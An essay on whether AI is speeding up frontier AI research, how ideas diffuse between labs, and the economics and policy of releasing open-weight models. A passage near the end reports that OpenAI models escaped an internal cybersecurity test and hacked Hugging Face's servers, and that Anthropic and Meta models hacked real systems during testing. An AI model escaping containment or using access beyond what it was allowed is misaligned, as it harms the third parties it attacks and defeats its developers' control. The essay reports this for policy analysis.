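AI solved famous mathematical problems in the same months, but those problems came with a clear statement of what would count as a solution. A researcher looking for a better training method has to decide what to try and judge whether a small improvement will hold at full scale. AI may be improving at this work too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

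### Whether the frontier has sped up

OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss looks at first like the strongest evidence that AI is accelerating AI research. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

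GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This means the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects another jump in abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about half.

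In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, it takes a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69.

It's far from clear that AI caused this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. When it solved the problem in early 2026, the gains from two years of human work appeared at once. The data fit this explanation well, since Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining had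 hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The post also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Two such indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

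METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence because METR had internal access. Over eleven weeks, it reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

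If knowledge had been doubling every year, a four-month lead would give an advantage of 1.26. At 1.9 times that pace, the same lead would give 1.55, which is a worthwhile gain but still far below 16.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance explains even this. In a recent comment on a May 2024 thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI also dates a general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, although one of its four measures shows none.

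On this reading, the slow spread of an idea only looks like AI doing research. The lag would be surprisingly long, given that DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did. A company can evidently copy the basic method quickly and still take much longer to get full value from it.

### Do ideas still reach the followers?

Some economists think a slow spread of knowledge like this has already changed the American economy. In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates studied why industries had become more concentrated since about 1980, with higher profit margins and fewer new firms. Using a model in which firms compete for the lead in each industry, they found that slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers explained most of the change. The other causes they tested were lower company taxes, larger research subsidies and higher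 costs of entry.

In Akcigit and Ates's model, a follower has some chance each year of learning enough to draw level with the leader. If that chance fell from 20% to 10%, to use invented numbers, the average wait would rise from five years to ten. Many followers then give up, because one more improvement still leaves them far behind. Leaders face less of a threat and may also do less research, as Arrow would have predicted. Akcigit and Ates didn't observe ideas moving between firms. They inferred from the effects that ideas were spreading more slowly, so something else that hurts followers could look the same in their data. They also noted that patents had become more concentrated in the firms that already held the most.

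AI could speed diffusion up again. A follower needs its own experts to make use of other people's research, and it can now rent some of that expertise from AI providers. An open-weight model capable of research is more useful, because anyone with enough chips can run copies of the model instead of just reading the papers it produces. Willison mentions that Kimi K3 has already designed a chip for running a small model built on its own architecture.

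Leaders can limit this help by keeping their best research models for themselves or by giving worse answers to people who seem to be building competing systems, as Anthropic did for a while. OpenAI's chart of its pretraining loss includes an internal model that is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model it sells. The commenter gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model that shared its pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published that proof in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if the guess is right, its researchers had such a model at least two months before anyone else. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people about the value of its agents, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

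Automation may also stop rivals from learning through a company's employees. Managers in the Yale survey learned about rivals' processes by hiring their researchers and talking to their employees, but they couldn't hire away OpenAI's AI agents or talk to them. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now post questions in one of its main internal help channels, and that a team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance fell. Agents answer many of those questions instead. Over time, fewer employees may know how the company solved a problem, and those who leave would take less knowledge with them. The agents' records are still nonrival, so a thief could copy them all at once.

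The information followers most need may be hard to get from papers anyway. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training settings made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 580,000 times less computing than K2.5, so the balance could be different at the frontier. If it isn't, followers have more to gain from a leader's data than from a design like KDA. Developers rarely publish their data, although distillation lets a follower extract some of its value.

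Developers have become more open about how fast they are moving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Neither curve shows how to make the same progress, but a rival that sees a large improvement learns that such an improvement is possible. Anthropic was less open about what caused its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". So Anthropic, at least, believes that a good description of how its research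 sped up could help rivals speed up theirs.

### What to watch for

Secrecy and a shortage of chips can both keep followers behind, and they leave different traces.

| What to look at | If ideas spread | If secrets keep leaders ahead | If compute keeps leaders ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lag when progress speeds up | Shrinks at least as much as the doubling time | Stays at several months | Shrinks only for followers with plenty of chips |
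| A leader publishes an important method | Followers already had something similar | Followers jump forward | Followers understand it but can't use it at full scale |
| A follower publishes an important method | Leaders adopt it | Leaders already had it | Leaders adopt it and gain more than its inventor |
| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | Short | Long, and growing | Long only if there are too few chips to serve customers |

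Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the closed models' doubling time halved and the open models' lag stayed the same, that figure would rise to three. Recently, though, the task length of open models has been doubling faster than that of closed ones. This supports Hanson's view so far, but the comparison leaves out models that developers haven't released.

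The next year should also help to settle the argument between METR and nostalgebraist. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted reasoning training late, its progress should continue at about the same pace. If it sped up because its own models are doing research, each better model should speed it up again. In that case OpenAI should also improve faster than it has since 2024, on broad measures of ability as well as on pretraining loss.

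## When a shared idea can do harm

Even a developer with no competitors might have reason to keep an idea private, because some of the people who use it may do harm.

Arrow's case for a price of zero assumes that each extra user benefits without making anyone else worse off. Suppose a million people each gain $1,000 from a free model, for a total of $1 billion. If ten others each use it to do $200 million of damage, society ends up $1 billion worse off. Charging for the model wouldn't solve this, because an attacker may be willing to pay more than a student. The developer would have to exclude particular people, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

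A developer also can't undo a release. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a new model is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. The invented figures below give the average value of three choices.

- Release the weights now. Society gains $10 billion if the model is harmless and loses $50 billion if it isn't, for an average gain of $4 billion.
- Offer a closed service. Fewer people benefit, so the gain is $8 billion, but the developer can withdraw a dangerous model after $5 billion of damage. The average gain is $6.7 billion.
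- Test first, then release the weights if the model is harmless. The delay costs $1 billion of the benefit, so a perfect test gives an average gain of $8.1 billion. If the test misses half of the dangerous models, the average falls to $5.6 billion.

Releasing immediately is better than never releasing, but it is the worst of these three choices. Which of the other two is better depends on how good the tests are.

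AISI says that a developer who posts weights gives up the ability to watch for misuse, improve safeguards, choose who has access and withdraw the model. Safeguards built into the recent open models it tested barely hindered its hacking evaluations. Some people still lack the computing power to run open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running K3, which puts it out of reach of many small attackers and many small hospitals.

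### Amodei's case for testing

In a July post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei describes two dangers. He worries more about the first, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. The second danger is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may increase this danger.

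He still opposes a ban on American businesses using open models, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he says has never been his goal. Besides chip controls and action against distillation, he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release. Start-ups and academics with less capable models would be exempt. He would use the tests to determine whether openness makes a given model too risky. For this to work, China would have to take part, and he thinks it might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons out of self-interest.

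Critics see this as disguised licensing. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, compared it to the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Amodei answered that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

The critics' position is closer to Amodei's than it seems. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if everyone has to rent capable AI from a few companies, and opposes restrictions based on uncertain forecasts. But the essay accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release. They still disagree about what should happen when a test is inconclusive. Amodei doesn't say, while the essay would allow release unless there was good evidence of an unacceptable risk.

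Pre-release testing already happens, and developers can act on the results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside testers got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before its launch. They found an early version without its external filters rarely refused one set of worrying biology requests. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

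Anyone testing an open model has to assume that somebody will remove its refusals. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, on this assumption. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

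CAISI and its British counterpart tested K3's hacking ability in the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights. K3 fully succeeded at none of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20, according to TechInformed. The result was fairly reassuring, but neither agency could have made the Beijing company delay the release if the result had been alarming.

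Mandatory tests would also help Anthropic commercially. It already tests its models, so the rule would raise its costs less than a newcomer's.

### Attack and defence

Microsoft's letter argues that broad access to AI strengthens defenders. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone create a pandemic quickly from widely available materials. Defending against one takes years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

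The difference between rival and nonrival goods helps explain why shared knowledge might do more harm in biology than in hacking. A software patch is nonrival, so one engineer's fix can protect a billion computers. A vaccine's formula is also nonrival, but its doses are rival. Each dose protects one person, so factories have to make billions of them. An attacker's knowledge can spread as fast as a file in both fields, but a defence can spread nearly that fast only in software.

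Software defenders have to guard everything, because an attacker needs only one success. If a company has 100 systems and each has a 99% chance of being secure, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is open to attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the balance between attack and defence as an open question, though it cites one study that found attackers ahead in biology.

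### Defenders who run their own models

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that closed models aren't safe just because they are closed, since they can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them concentrates the risk.

Stout also argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, so open models running locally may be the only affordable way to catch phishing or check logs on that scale. He thinks the closed laboratories should secure their own systems before asking for limits on anyone else's models. Thompson wants defenders to have the best models, including closed ones. He complained in July that government directives effectively barred defenders from using Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol for cybersecurity and left them dependent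 on Chinese models.

A break-in at Hugging Face that month gave them their best example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the day K3 launched, said an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions using leading models through commercial services. The services' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

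Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

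An open model therefore helped to repair damage done by closed ones. This is good evidence that the developer of a closed model can lose control of it, and that defenders need a model that nobody else can switch off. It is weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being several months behind the best closed models in hacking. Commey also points out that the accounts don't show that releasing more weights would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

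Open models also cost defenders more than the price of downloading them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes them as useful for drafting patches and for analysing private code that a company can't send to an outside service. But a cheap model that raises many false alarms can be expensive to use. Suppose it produces 1,000 reports of possible flaws at $1 each, only 50 of the flaws are real, and each report takes $100 of an engineer's time to check. Each real flaw then costs $2,020 to find. A more accurate model that costs $20 a report but finds the same 50 flaws in 200 reports reduces that to $480.

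### Releasing later

As a compromise between a ban and immediate release, a developer could give defenders a model first and publish the weights later. Supporters of this approach accept that sharing is valuable, since everyone eventually gets the model, and object only to the timing.

Commey assumes that withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Suppose that within a year 86% of well-funded attackers would have found a substitute, through theft, distillation or a rival's release, but only 39% of defenders would have. Releasing the model would then give the capability to the other 14% of those attackers and the other 61% of defenders, but also to nearly all amateur attackers, who had no other way to get it. Whether release is wise depends partly on how much harm the amateurs could do.

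For a delay to work, defenders have to finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If both times are random with constant rates, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the delay in years.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | 6-month delay | 1-year delay |
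| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 months | 13 months | 60% | 70% |
| 5 months | 3 months | 37% | 38% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 18% | 26% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 10% | 11% |

A longer delay hardly helps when attackers have another source. Faster defence helps in every case, so a developer that wants its delay to help should base its length on how many patches have been installed rather than on a fixed date.

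Commey compared permanent control, delayed release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44% and delayed release in 31%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Permanent control was best in only 8% of cases under a narrow range but in 32% under a wide one. Even safeguards that an expert can remove had some value, because they deter casual misuse.

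A delay also benefits closed developers commercially, because it gives them exclusive sales during the months when, according to Dean Ball, they recover much of a model's cost. Organisations with early access benefit too, since they can fix their systems before smaller competitors can.

### Sharing safety methods, or sharing with fewer people

Another compromise is to publish safety methods and keep dangerous capabilities private, much as Bostrom suggested. The reasoning is that a good safeguard is nonrival, so everyone should have it, including competitors. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models and share the methods with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

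This line would be easier to draw if a developer could remove the dangerous part of a model before releasing the rest. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested leaving certain material out of the training data. In protein models, this largely spared other abilities while weakening the targeted one, but further training could sometimes restore it. Filtering may therefore delay misuse without making a release permanently safe.

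Closed developers give up little under this arrangement because they don't sell their safety methods. Open developers gain if governments let them keep releasing weights because safeguards have improved. Hedlin also proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars for American open models that meet standards of performance and safety, and that closed laboratories sell the right to distil their models. Both kinds of company would then earn money from sharing.

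A developer could instead limit a capability to people it has vetted, such as hospitals' security teams, which would make it what economists call a club good. Supporters concede that defenders need the capability but don't trust the public with it. Small organisations may not get onto the list, and Thompson objects that attackers will get similar models anyway. Commey suggests two options, either of which might have helped Hugging Face: an emergency mode for identified investigators, or a vetted, unpublished model that an organisation keeps on its own machines.

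A company that stands to gain from restricting or releasing its model is not a reliable judge of which to do. Under vetted access, the developer keeps its subscription income and its customers' data whether or not the restriction improves security, so Commey expects some developers to restrict more than is good for society. A company can also restrict too little, when it releases a model to undercut a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

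### Measuring uplift and time

The dispute is easier to settle one capability at a time. The first thing to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The main set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant.

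That result may already be out of date. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could find more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did beat those with only the internet on biology tasks done entirely on a computer.

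Laboratory uplift doesn't directly measure real-world danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected a future finding of fivefold uplift to go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A release decision also requires measuring uplift for defenders, but Commey lists the extra protection from broader access among the quantities nobody has measured.

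The second thing to measure is how long defence takes compared with the lag before an open model has the same capability. If defenders need D months and the lag is L months, they are exposed for D − L months. With a lag of four to seven months, as AISI found for hacking, a flaw that takes three months to fix everywhere needn't leave anyone exposed. If biology had the same lag and a defence took two years, people would be exposed for 17 to 20 months.

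A leading developer can't close a gap that long by keeping its own weights private, because a follower releases the open model. Either the followers would also have to hold back, which is why Amodei wants China to take part in testing, or governments would have to start building the defence before any model has the capability.
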